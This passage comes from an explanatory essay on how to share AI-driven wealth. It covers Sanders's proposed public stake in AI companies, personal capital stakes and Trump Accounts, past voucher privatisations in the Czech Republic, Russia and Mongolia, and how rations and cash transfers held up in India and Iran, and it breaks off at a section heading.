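**yearly payment per person = value of companies × share owned × payout rate / population**

For Sanders's fund to be worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI was seeking new investment in late September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public set out a path to more than $2 trillion, as Basu reports. With a 5% payout and 340 million people:

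| Public stake | Value of stake | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $1,029 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $103 |
| 5% of a company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $10 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $2 trillion | $100 billion | $15 |

A family of four would get about $4,100 a year from Sanders's fund, which would cover two-thirds of the $6,000 rent rise in the first example. It would get $41 a year from a fund that owned 5% of OpenAI. Even if a fund owned half of the shares, the companies would have to be worth about $163 trillion, nearly 12 times as much as now, for it to pay everyone $12,000 a year.

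Sanders's own figure is probably too high initially, because it uses today's share prices. Investors would pay less for companies whose directors could overrule them to pursue other goals. If the companies lost 30% of their value when the bill passed, the payment would fall to $720.

### Where would the cash come from?

Young companies usually pay no dividends, because they spend whatever they earn on growing. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable.

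The companies would also have to pay out more than the fund receives, because a company must pay the same dividend on every share of the same kind. To send $350 billion to a fund that owned half of their shares, they would need to pay out $700 billion, with the other half going to private investors. Together, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American firms, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

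Supporters of a fund can reply that shareholders also gain when share prices rise. If the shares rise by 10% a year, the fund can sell 5% of its holdings and still be worth 4.5% more at the end of the year. The bill wouldn't allow payouts that require such sales, because each sale would also give up votes. A fund meant more for income than for control wouldn't need that restriction.

Large sales could push prices down, though. Selling $350 billion of shares a year means selling about $1.4 billion each trading day. Investors could absorb this if most of the shares were in big listed companies and the fund announced its sales in advance. They trade well over ten times as much in Nvidia's shares alone on an ordinary day. Selling shares in an unlisted company would be much harder. OpenAI, for example, has delayed its plans to list, and $350 billion is nearly 12 times what it was trying to raise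 from private investors in September.

A government could also let the fund grow for ten years before paying anyone. More of the companies might be profitable and publicly traded by then, but waiting wouldn't help someone who loses her job next year.

### One industry or the whole market

A fund that owns only AI companies is risky. If their shares fell by half, Sanders's payment would eventually fall from $1,029 to about $515. His office writes that the companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families that had come to rely on the money would still lose it. A fund can make payments fall more gradually by basing them on its average value over several years, but only if it has cash to pay out.

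There is a good argument for taking some of this risk. People worry that AI will take their jobs and make its owners rich, and AI shares should pay most in that case. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but more people keep their wages.

The argument for owning shares in AI companies is weaker if the profits end up elsewhere. Nordhaus found that innovators have kept only about 2% of the value they create. If competition keeps AI cheap, much of the profit could go to banks, drug companies and landowners that use it. A fund that owned a small part of every large company would also share in those profits. Norway and Alaska both spread their money widely, partly because their economies already depend heavily on oil. An AI fund could also diversify by gradually exchanging AI shares for others, if the law let it sell.

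### An owner that also regulates

DeHaven warns that a government can't be neutral towards companies it partly owns. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can take them to court. An official deciding whether to delay a dangerous model might hesitate if the delay would shrink everyone's dividend a month before an election. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions conflicts over regulation.

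But the government already taxes these companies' profits at 21%. If it also owned 5% of the shares, its claim on an extra dollar of profit would rise from 21 cents to about 25 cents, which seems too little to change how officials behave. Under Sanders's bill, its claim would rise to about 60 cents.

The attention a public fund attracts may matter more than the money. Millions of people would notice a smaller dividend, while few follow corporate tax receipts. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. Voters who own part of OpenAI might be more willing to rescue it. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money.

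Norway reduces the conflict by keeping each stake small and leaving the votes to the central bank. Sanders sees the votes as an advantage. Regulators often learn about a risky decision after a company has made it, whereas directors can learn about it beforehand and vote against it. But according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, rival companies could coordinate through these same directors. The bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate competitors, but this would be hard to enforce when one owner holds half of every company.

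DeHaven also objects to the comparison with Alaska and Norway, where governments saved money from resources they already owned or controlled. The American government doesn't own AI companies, so it would have to take the shares. Sanders answers that human knowledge is a public resource too. This is a fair argument for some public claim, but it doesn't justify setting the claim at 50% or limiting it to Americans, since people all over the world wrote the books and code.

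### Would companies invest less?

Taking shares once, without warning, needn't discourage later investment, because nobody can avoid the tax by investing less. But investors would have to believe that the government wouldn't do it again, and under Sanders's bill it would keep taking shares. Whenever a company issued new shares, to raise money or pay its staff, it would have to give the fund the same number free.

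Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, with private owners and the fund each holding $50 billion. It sells new shares for $10 billion to build a data centre that will be worth $15 billion. The company is then worth $115 billion, and the fund still holds half, or $57.5 billion. The new investors will only buy if their shares are worth the $10 billion they pay. That leaves the earlier private owners with $47.5 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion, even though the data centre is worth $5 billion more than it cost. They would gain only if it were worth more than $20 billion.

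If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, its shares would be worth $105 billion after subtracting the debt, and the private owners would have $52.5 billion. Companies would therefore borrow more, which is easy for a big firm with steady revenue but hard for a young one that is losing money.

Young companies would also have a reason to stay small. One with AI sales of $190 million a year would lose half of its shares if those sales grew by a little over $10 million. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the bill a war on start-ups, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. Legislators could avoid the sudden jump by raising the fund's share gradually, for instance from nothing at $200 million of sales to 50% at $10 billion.

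The fund could solve the problem with new shares by paying for its half. Norway does something similar with oil. It takes 78% of the profits but lets companies deduct what they spend, so the state in effect bears most of the cost of a new well and companies keep drilling. An American fund that worked this way would have to put up $5 billion towards the $10 billion data centre, and in years of heavy investment it might have little left to pay out.

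## Personal capital stakes for every citizen

Alaskans lost half their 2016 dividend because the state owned the investments and politicians decided how much to pay out. Under universal basic capital, each person would instead own shares, or part of an index fund, in their own name. Companies would pay them dividends directly, and nobody would need to vote on the amount.

The income would also keep up with profits without any formula. If companies earned three times as much and paid out the same proportion, every dividend would triple. Trammell and Ho add that owners still get their dividends if a company moves abroad, where a national tax might not reach it.

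A later government could still tax the dividends heavily. But cancelling people's shares would be harder than cutting Alaska's payment, which took one veto, because it would mean taking property from millions of named owners, and many constitutions allow that only with compensation.

Personal stakes in AI companies would act as insurance, as a public fund's shares would, a point Growiec and colleagues take from Korinek and Lockwood. The state can provide this insurance much more cheaply by handing out shares early. If it gives each person $5,000 of AI shares now and their value rises twentyfold, each person has $100,000. A government that waited until after the rise would have to spend $100,000 per person to provide the same stake.

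People could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might provide the shares anyway. People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership may also protect everyone, including non-owners, from a few very rich people gaining too much political influence. And large investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't.

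### From Meade to Trump Accounts

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked what people would do if automation made output per worker very high but almost all of it went to a few owners. He wanted to spread property widely, partly by taxing large inheritances, so that most people would live on both wages and income from capital.

In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the American economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons, which they could use only to buy shares. Their holdings would return to the state when they died. They could swap shares but never sell them for money, so rich people couldn't buy out poorer ones.

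The closest American policy so far is the Trump Account, an investment account for children that launched on 4 July 2026. The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025) sets out the rules. The Treasury contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, if an adult applies for it. Family, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year. The money must go into an index fund that holds mainly American companies and charges no more than 0.1% a year. The law rules out indexes that cover a single industry, according to a Treasury document in the Federal Register, so parents can't choose a fund that holds only AI companies.

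Families can't withdraw the money before the year the child turns 18. From then on, the account follows the rules for an ordinary retirement account. The owner can take money out, but usually pays an extra 10% tax on withdrawals before age 59½, with exceptions for uses such as university costs or a first home.

On 1 October the government automatically opened accounts for 60 million children, bringing the total to 70 million (Greene, 2026, *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts*). But an adult has to claim the account before the child receives the $1,000. By early December only about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received it, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026).

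An experiment in Oklahoma shows how much requiring parents to open accounts themselves can reduce participation. In 2007, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis arranged for one group of newborns to get accounts containing $1,000 automatically, while parents in another group had to open the accounts themselves. Nineteen years later, all the children in the first group still have accounts, compared with about 6% in the second.

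The sums are still small. EconoTimes reports that 27 million Trump Accounts held a little over $9 billion, or about $330 each. If the $1,000 earns 5% a year after inflation, it will grow to about $2,400 in 18 years, which could provide roughly $96 a year at a 4% yield. A family that adds $5,000 every year could give its child over $140,000 at the same return, so the accounts may widen the gap between rich and poor young adults.

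A stake that people could live on would have to be far larger. At a 4% yield, each person would need $300,000 to receive $12,000 a year. For all 270 million American adults, this comes to $81 trillion, about two and a half times the country's yearly output.

### Why machines could become the bottleneck

Growiec and colleagues use a simple model to work out who would earn what after transformative AI arrives. In the model, output needs both physical capital and thinking work:

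**output = F(physical capital, thinking work)**

**thinking work = G(human work, AI)**

Physical capital, such as factories, robots and the computers that AI runs on, and thinking work can't easily replace each other. Engineers can't make cars without a factory, and a factory makes nothing without people or software to run it. When two inputs depend on each other like this, most of the income goes to the owners of the scarcer one.

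Humans and AI can share thinking work in three ways, which follow in stages. At the first stage, AI is only a tool that makes people more productive but can't work without them. At the second, AI does some essential tasks alone and people move to the others. At both stages human thinking remains scarce, so labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run. At the third, AI can do every essential task alone, and the supply of thinking work no longer depends on the number of people.

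A numerical version of the model shows what happens next. If the two ingredients count equally and are moderately hard to substitute for each other, then

**output = 2 × capital × thinking / (capital + thinking)**

**capital's share of income = thinking / (capital + thinking)**

With 100 units of physical capital, and AI doing all of the thinking, the results are:

| Thinking work | Output | Capital's share | Revenue from a 20% tax on capital income | Revenue from a 20% tax on AI income |
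|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 900 | 180 | 90% | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| 9,900 | 198 | 99% | 39.2 | 0.4 |

From the first row to the last, thinking work grows 99-fold but output doesn't quite double, because there aren't enough machines to carry out the extra ideas. Capital's share approaches 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero. The distribution of income then depends almost entirely on who owns the machines.

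### Stakes, capital taxes and token taxes

In a hypothetical economy of ten people, one person owns all the capital, the capital earns $1 million a year, and nobody earns wages. The government takes 30% of the capital and divides it equally among all ten. Each person then gets $30,000 a year from their stake, and the original owner's total income is $730,000. A 30% tax on capital income, shared equally, would produce the same incomes.

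In both cases the gap between the owner and everyone else falls from $1 million to $700,000. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of incomes relative to the average. Variance squares such gaps, so their measure falls to 49% of its original level.

If capital income then grows tenfold, each stake pays $300,000, but the tax-funded payment keeps up only if the law raises it in line with capital income. The researchers therefore conclude that only two policies lastingly reduce inequality: capital stakes, and cash funded by capital taxes and indexed to capital income.

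Growiec and colleagues suspect that stakes would hold up better than a tax in practice, though they call this prediction speculative. Under a tax, the original owner still controls all of the capital and has reason to hide income, move it abroad or lobby for a slower-rising payment.

They expect a token tax to work well only at first. It might initially reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. But it taxes the abundant ingredient, so its revenue shrinks relative to the economy, as the last column of the table shows.

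This conclusion depends on how the tax works. The model separates payments for AI software from payments for the computers that run it. A token tax like the one Irwin and colleagues propose would instead add a percentage to the customer's whole bill, which also covers chips and data centres. If computers became the bottleneck, more of the bill would go to their owners, and the tax would still collect part of that money.

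### What the model assumes

Capital's share approaches 100% only if AI's thinking keeps growing faster than the stock of machines. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. If the rates were exactly equal, capital's share would settle below 100% and AI software would keep earning income. That could happen if robots became good at building more robots and chip factories.

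The researchers also assume that each ingredient earns roughly what it contributes. An AI company without rivals could charge more than that and keep much of the income that goes to machine owners in the model. The researchers further assume that, without new policies, ownership of capital becomes neither more nor less concentrated, and that people stay in control of AI.

The model leaves out land and energy. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on them to have much the same effect as a capital tax in the long run. But if land became the bottleneck, landowners would get the growing share of income, and a tenant with shares in robot companies could lose much of her dividend to higher rent. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's finding that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that has been fairly flat, so such a shift might take a long time. A government could guard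 against it by including land and buildings in everyone's stake.

Finally, people must not be able to transfer their stakes or build up larger ones. Otherwise, Growiec and colleagues write, the stakes' effectiveness in reducing inequality "would collapse". Governments have given shares to whole populations before, so there is some evidence on this.

### Czech vouchers

After communism fell, the Czechoslovak government wanted to sell thousands of companies to people who had very little money. Adults could buy a book of vouchers for about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, and use them to bid for shares. A guest in Radio Prague's *Thirty years later, was voucher privatisation a good decision?* calls the program "a sort of giveaway scheme".

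The law banned trade in the voucher books. The economist Oldrich Kyn criticised the ban in *Market With Vouchers and Investment Funds*, a 1992 lecture in Prague, because without trading nobody knew what the books were worth. By the end of 1991 fewer than a million people had shown interest. Then private investment funds, led by the Harvard Fund, promised to buy people's shares later for 10,000 or 15,000 crowns, or more. A book cost a week's wages and the funds were promising at least two months' pay, so people rushed to register.

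Most voucher holders let the funds bid for them. Funds got 72% of the voucher points in the first round, according to *Investment Privatization*. By the time the programme ended, it had given 6 million people shares in 1,849 companies, The Moscow Times reported in *Share Program Ends*. But in 1996 about 15 funds owned two-thirds of all shares on the Prague stock exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996).

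So control became concentrated, even though people couldn't legally sell their vouchers and ownership remained wide on paper. Small shareholders had little power over the people who managed their money, and some lost most of it. A Czech court later tried the Harvard Fund's founder, Viktor Kožený, in his absence and convicted him of fraud. It is less clear how many people sold their shares, or at what price.

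### Russian vouchers

Russia let people sell their privatisation vouchers from the start. An earlier law had provided for privatisation accounts that nobody could trade, but the minister in charge, Anatoly Chubais, made the vouchers tradable, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher*. From October 1992 about 144 million Russians each received a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, about $40 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization*. They could exchange it for shares, put it into a fund or sell it.

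The price changed enormously during the voucher's short life:

| Date | Price in roubles | Approximate price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1993 | 3,950 | $6 |
| 25 March 1994 | nearly 50,000 | $29 |
| 1 June 1994 | 20,000 | $10 |

Someone who sold a voucher in March 1993 got about a fifth of what they could have sold it for a year later. Some people sold for even less. The Moscow Times' *Every Mongolian Gains From IPO* (2011) describes Russians who swapped vouchers for vodka or flour with traders, some of whom later became very rich.

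In a June 1994 poll, about 46% of Russians had invested their privatization vouchers, 30% had sold them, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*. Some of those who invested chose unlicensed funds that collapsed while the directors disappeared with the money. Still, more than 40 million people owned shares in companies or funds when the programme ended, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*.

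The vouchers were a bargain for anyone who could afford to buy them in bulk. Even at their highest price, all 144 million were worth only about $4 billion. The government had set aside 35% of the shares in large state companies for voucher holders, so this price implied a total value of around $12 billion for the companies, which included much of Russia's oil and gas industry. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who studied the programme, call the market's valuation of Russian firms "remarkably low".

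Vouchers were only part of the reason ownership became so concentrated. In 1995 the government also let a few well-connected banks take large stakes in some of the most valuable companies at low prices. Small shareholders could do little to stop them, and many Russians had already sold.

### Mongolia's shares and cash

In 2011 Mongolia's government decided to give citizens 20% of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company with a huge coal deposit. Each person received 1,072 shares, which the government valued at 933 tugrik each, according to GoGo Mongolia's *Earnings Per Share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi Stands at MNT 48*. At that price, each person's shares were worth about 1 million tugrik, or $760 in 2012. People could sell the shares only to the government, and only when it offered to buy.

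The offers tended to come just before elections. In spring 2012, the government offered 1 million tugrik for a full set of shares. More than half the country chose the money, according to a June 2012 press report on assa.mn. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* mentions only elderly people receiving the full amount, so many others may have asked for cash without getting it. Students could also exchange half their shares for tuition fees. Before the 2016 election, everyone could sell about a third of their shares for 300,426 tugrik.

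By 2020, when the company was about to pay its first large dividend, around 1.08 million people, a third of the population, still had all 1,072 of their shares. Each was entitled to 96,480 tugrik ($34). Selling may still have been reasonable, since an elderly person who took $760 in 2012 could use it straight away, while those who kept their shares waited eight years for $34.

The company has since become much more profitable. It made 1.5 trillion tugrik in the first nine months of 2026 and plans to list on a stock exchange in the first half of 2027, according to the public broadcaster МҮОНРТ's *Төрийн өмчит компаниудын ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээх бодлого үр дүнгээ өгч эхэлж* (2026). The company has about 15 billion shares, so a full set of 1,072 earned about 107,000 tugrik ($31) in those nine months. But the state holds about 85% of the shares and decides how much of the profit to pay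 out. In September the prime minister said the profit would go towards pensions, according to Shuud.mn's *Н.УЧРАЛ* (2026).

Mongolia also paid every citizen 21,000 tugrik a month in cash between 2010 and 2012. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, the fund behind these payments spent up to 18% of government revenue in 2012, about twice what it collected from mining. After the 2012 election, the government went back to making payments only for children. The fund left debts of more than 1 trillion tugrik, which its successor didn't clear until 2019. The shares have lasted much longer than the universal cash payments, partly because they cost the state little when the company made no profit.

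### Should people be able to sell?

Poor people often have good reasons to sell their stakes. A woman with a $10,000 stake that pays $400 a year may also owe $10,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. If she sells the stake and repays the debt, she gives up $400 a year in income but saves $2,000 in interest, so a ban on selling would cost her $1,600 a year.

Other people sell because they don't know what their shares are worth, or because someone cheats them. The shares usually go to people with more money. If 10% of the remaining holders sold their stakes each year, only 35% would still have them after ten years, and 12% after twenty. The sellers' children would inherit no stake, and ownership would again be concentrated among the wealthy.

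But a stake that its owner can't sell resembles a pension. Someone with $100,000 of shares may get $4,000 a year in dividends, which helps with the food bill but won't replace a salary. If she loses her job and falls behind on the rent, she can't sell shares to pay it. A child's Trump Account offers even less in an emergency, because the family can't withdraw the dividends either.

A total ban on transfers could also trap people in a bad investment. Roemer's rule avoids this by letting people swap shares in a failing company for others, but it still doesn't give them cash when they need it.

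### Partial rules

Several rules allow people to use some of their capital without letting them lose all of it at once. For a stake of $50,000 that pays 4% a year and doesn't otherwise grow, they compare as follows:

| Rule | Cash available in the first year, besides dividends | Stake after 20 years if the owner takes out as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | $50,000 | $0 |
| No sale | $0 | $50,000 |
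| One loan of up to 20% of the stake | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Sale of up to 5% of the remaining stake each year | $2,500 | about $17,900 |
| Free sale after ten years | $0 | $0 |

A loan seems best suited to a temporary emergency. If the owner borrows $10,000 at 5% interest and the lender keeps the stake's $2,000 of dividends each year, she repays the loan in about six years and still owns the whole stake. Until then she gets no income from the stake, which would be hard for someone who never finds another job.

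The limit would have to cover private lenders too. Otherwise someone could borrow $50,000 against the stake and sign over all future dividends, which would in effect be selling it. Trammell and Ho suggest limits on borrowing against a future basic income for the same reason, and point out that Americans can't legally borrow against their Social Security.

A waiting period gives people time to find out what their shares are worth. It would have helped Russians who sold in March 1993, although the companies' market value was very low even a year later. It does not help people who are still poor when it ends. Trump Accounts have a wait of about 18 years, after which a young adult can empty the account if she pays the taxes.

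A government could also allow sales at any time, but only to a public fund. This would stop private investors from buying up the shares cheaply, provided the fund paid a fair price. In Mongolia, politicians chose the price and timing of the government's purchases, which made them a way to win votes. For shares in listed companies, the law could require the fund to pay the market price on any day the owner wanted to sell. The fund could give the shares to newborn children, so one generation's sales wouldn't leave the next without capital.

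## Which form of support holds up best in a shock

Shares protect a household against some losses and expose it to others, and the same is true of every other form of support. To compare them, take four households that each earn $20,000 a year from work and gain another $10,000 a year from AI:

- The first uses free AI services that it values at $10,000.
- The second gets a fixed cash payment from the state.
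- The third gets a dividend from a public fund, which pays out its average income over the last five years.
- The fourth owns shares worth $250,000 that yield 4%.

These packages cost different amounts to provide. An AI company might spend a few hundred dollars on services that a family values at $10,000, while the state has to spend the full $10,000 on the second household. The example also favors free services, since the average user in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey valued a year of AI at only $1,494.

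Now suppose that one thing goes wrong at a time. The table gives what each household can spend in the first year on rent, food and everything else that costs money, measured at the old prices:

| Shock | Free services | Fixed cash | Fund dividend | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Pay halves | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Prices rise 30%, incomes don't | $15,385 | $23,077 | $23,077 | $23,077 |
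| Profits and share prices halve | $20,000 | $30,000 | $29,000 | $25,000 |
| Provider halves the free allowance | $20,000, and $5,000 less in services | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If necessities cost $18,000 a year, the first household's exposure is $8,000 when its pay halves and about $2,600 when prices rise. The other three households can still afford necessities after any one of these shocks, but not always after two at once.

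### Loss of earnings

When pay halves, a payment, a fund dividend and a share dividend are equally useful at first, but the fourth household can also sell shares. To keep spending $30,000 a year, it needs $20,000 on top of its remaining pay. In the first year, it gets half of this from dividends and the other $10,000 from selling shares. It has to sell slightly more each year as its dividends shrink, but if share prices stay level, the shares last more than 17 years, which is long enough to retrain or, for many people, to reach retirement.

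This works only if the law lets people sell. A rule letting them sell up to 5% of their stake each year would be enough at first, because it would release $12,500 in the first year. Under a complete ban, the fourth household would be no better off than the second.

Owning shares can also disqualify people from other help. In Britain, people with more than £16,000 in savings and investments can't get Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Unless AI shares were exempt, the fourth household might have to sell most of its stake before it got any help with the rent.

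### A rise in the price of necessities

After prices rise by 30%, the second household's $10,000 buys what $7,692 bought before. If companies raise their own prices and their profits also rise by 30%, the fourth household's dividends grow to $13,000 and buy as much as before. But if prices rise because oil or food has become scarce, many companies' costs also rise and their profits may fall.

The fund's dividend lags behind prices even when profits keep up with them. Because it is based on a five-year average, it rises only from $10,000 to $10,600 in the first year, which buys what $8,154 bought before. Averaging protects people from a sudden fall in profits but also delays their share of a rise.

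A state can index the cash payment to consumer prices, but AI might make the usual index misleading. Suppose half of the index consists of housing, food and energy, which become 30% more expensive, while AI makes the other half 30% cheaper. The index stays the same, so the payment does too. A poor household that spends 70% of its money on housing, food and energy now pays 12% more for the same purchases.

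A family would be better protected if the state guaranteed it the necessity itself. If rents rise by 30%, a rent-free flat that used to save the family $10,000 a year will save it $13,000. The best evidence that this kind of insurance works comes from India.

### Subsidised rice in India

India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat to eligible families far below the market price, through more than 500,000 shops. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2023) studied the system in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance*, using ten years of surveys of more than 500,000 households. The average household spent 52% of its budget on food, including 9% on rice.

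The value of the subsidy to a family is

**(market price − ration price) × kilograms bought**

Recipients paid an average of about 3.5 rupees a kilogram for rice that cost 9.9 rupees in the market. A family that bought 17 kilograms a month therefore saved about 109 rupees. If the market price rose by 10% and the ration price stayed the same, the family would save about 126 rupees, or 15% more. The support grows without officials measuring prices or approving an increase.

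This insurance is worth having only if an extra rupee matters more to the family when rice is expensive. It doesn't always, because people who grow rice for sale may be richer when the price is high. Gadenne and colleagues tested whether it does by checking whether families met India's official minimum for calories. Where the market price of rice was 10% higher, the share of households meeting the minimum was 1.3 percentage points lower, which would be about 16 million people across India. The drop was 1.9 points among the poorest fifth and 0.1 points among the richest.

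The researchers measured the effect of the rations by using the fact that states cut the ration price or let more families in at different times between 2003 and 2012. For a household without rations, a 10% price rise lowered the chance of meeting the minimum by 2.6 percentage points. Each 100 rupees of monthly subsidy reduced this drop by about 1.8 percentage points, so 147 rupees would have eliminated it. The average recipient got about three-quarters of that.

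The rations seem to have done more than make families richer. Gadenne and colleagues found that an extra 100 rupees of ordinary income was associated with less than a tenth as much protection against price rises as the rations gave. The gap is large, though this comparison is rougher than the main one because it relies on differences between richer and poorer families rather than on a change in policy.

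It may also help explain why many people prefer food to money, though economists usually recommend money. The International Growth Centre's *In-kind transfers as insurance* cites a survey across several Indian states in which 67% of respondents preferred food to cash of the same value. People who prefer food often say they fear unstable prices.

Cash can provide the same insurance if it rises with the local price. In the researchers' model, this is the ideal policy, and rations are a substitute when governments lack good local price data. A rich country could link part of a basic income to local rents instead of providing flats. In either case, the state takes on the risk and has to pay more when prices are high.

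The important choice for AI policy is what to guarantee. A right to AI would protect people from expensive AI, just as a right to rice protects them from expensive rice. But AI is getting cheaper, while housing, which a right to AI wouldn't cover, is getting more expensive.

### Iran's cash payments

Iran replaced cheap necessities with a fixed amount of cash, the opposite of what the Indian evidence suggests doing. Its currency then lost much of its value.

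On 19 December 2010, Iran's government raised the price of petrol fourfold and of diesel ninefold, and bread became more expensive too. It offered every Iranian about $40 a month in compensation. This was worth 26% of the median income in 2011, according to *Cash Transfers, Food Consumption, and Nutrition of the Poor in Iran* (Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour, 2020). The government had wanted to pay only poorer families but had no reliable way to identify them.

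At first the payments worked well. *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran* (Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri, 2019) used a national survey from 2011/12 to calculate how many people would have been poor without them. The end of the subsidies had raised prices by about 21%. About 12% of Iranians were poor, compared with 22% without the payments. In rural areas, the payments cut poverty from 44% to 23%. The calculation leaves out any effects on how much people worked or on the wider economy. Mostafavi-Dehzooei and colleagues compared families that got their first payment at once with families that waited three months, and found that the money improved poor people's diets.

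But the government paid out more than it collected from higher energy prices. According to the Economic Research Forum's *From energy subsidies to universal basic income* (2017), it printed money to cover a deficit of about 25%, and inflation reached 35% in 2013. International sanctions were tightening at the same time, so the payments weren't the only cause of the inflation.

The payment hardly changed. Over five years, prices more than doubled, and the payments' effect on poverty shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 6.4, according to Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran* (2018). By 2019, the average payment was worth only 3% of the median income. If prices rose by 15% a year, the $10,000 received by the second household in the example would buy only what $5,000 buys now after about five years.

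Inflation reduced the value of everyone's payment without a government decision, but cutting the payments openly proved much harder. In 2014 the government decided to stop paying the richest fifth of the population, but Enami and colleagues report that it removed only a very small part of this group because of public pressure. In November 2019, when the government raised petrol prices again and protests followed, it nearly doubled the payments.

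Indexing the payment would have protected families only if the state had enough real income to fund it. Iran had an unusual opportunity because the state owned the energy it was selling. It could have promised people a fixed share of the revenue instead of a fixed number of rials, and the payment would have risen with energy prices.

In January 2026, Iran made a similar change to its food subsidies. Fortune (2026) reports that the government stopped spending $10 billion a year on subsidising imports and instead promised most people about $7 a month in credit for certain goods only. Food inflation was 64%. At that rate, a fixed credit buys 39% less food after a year.

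This credit guarantees an amount of money rather than an amount of food, so it provides none of the insurance that Indian rations do, even though it resembles help in kind. According to Financial Tribune, a basic food basket cost as much as 86% of the minimum income in early 2026, even after the vouchers. In June, Iranians were still complaining that vouchers and wage rises lagged behind prices, as Ameri (2026) reports in *Iranians struggle to buy food as war drives up prices*. A fixed housing voucher would have the same weakness if rents rose.

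### Rations and cash in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic cut incomes and disrupted food supplies at the same time. In India, the government doubled the grain ration for poor families by adding 5 free kilograms per person a month. *Changes in the household expenditure basket in India during COVID-19* (Choudhuri and Desai, 2026) compares the budgets of 4,266 households in and around Delhi in 2019 and 2021.

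After adjusting for inflation, income per person fell by 36%, but total spending fell by only about 10%. People mostly cut back on things they buy infrequently, such as clothing and appliances, and kept up their spending on food. Households with ration cards for the poor spent about 5% more on food per person than before the pandemic. They used some of what they saved on grain to buy more lentils and vegetables.

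Households without any ration card spent 4.5% less on food. The government had said they could get free grain too, but only about 28% did. The cards may not explain the whole difference, because people without them, such as recent migrants, may have had a harder pandemic for other reasons. If we value subsidised grain at market prices, food spending by households without cards fell by 2.8%, which could be due to chance.

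Cash also had delivery problems. Dutta, Ghosh and Husain (2021), in *Ensuring food security during pandemics*, surveyed mothers of young children in rural Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Of the eligible households, 92% had received free rations and 81% had received cash, but only half had received the full 1,500 rupees. People who knew the village leader had benefited from four support schemes on average, and others from three. Shukla, Thapliyal and Webster found that in the first weeks of India's lockdown, some people didn't realise the money had reached their accounts.

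Evidence from other countries seems to favour cash. *Impact of COVID-19 on food insecurity* (Dasgupta and Robinson, 2022) analysed repeated phone surveys from 11 countries. Depending on the country and the month, people who received cash were 10 to 31 percentage points less likely to have skipped a meal, while people who received food were 5 to 30 points more likely to have skipped one. This is probably because governments and charities sent food to places where people were already going hungry, but the surveys can't separate that from the effect of the food itself. A similar bias could make cash look better than it was, for instance if it went to people with bank accounts and they were less poor to begin with.

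Dutta and colleagues recommend giving people both rations, so that they get enough calories, and cash, so that they can buy a more varied diet. A comparable mix for the second household in the example might be $4,000 in cash and a $6,000 rent reduction that holds however much rents rise. Either form of support has to reach people before the shock comes. In Delhi, families who already had a ration card got their grain, but most families without one didn't, even after the government waived the card requirement.

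### A fall in profits and share prices

When profits halve, the fourth household's dividends fall to $5,000 at once. The third household gets $9,000 in the first year, because the average still includes four good years. If profits don't recover, its payment falls by another $1,000 each year until it reaches $5,000 in the fifth year. If profits recover after two years, the payment never falls below $8,000.

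To smooth its dividends, the fund has to pay out money it isn't receiving. If profits stay low, it pays the household $10,000 more over the first four years than it earns on the household's behalf. It therefore needs a reserve equal to a normal year's dividend, or it must sell shares while they are cheap. A family could smooth its own income by saving part of its dividends in good years, but the poorest families may have nothing to spare.

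Halving the dividend is a severe test. During the financial crisis, the American stock market fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, but dividends from the large companies in the S&P 500 fell by only about a fifth in 2009. Companies try not to cut dividends, so a household that lives on dividends is safer than one that regularly sells shares. Someone who owns only AI companies faces more danger, as many of them pay no dividend.

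The first two households lose nothing directly when profits halve. But the state may collect less tax, and an AI company under pressure from its investors may offer less to people who don't pay.

### Changes to free AI services

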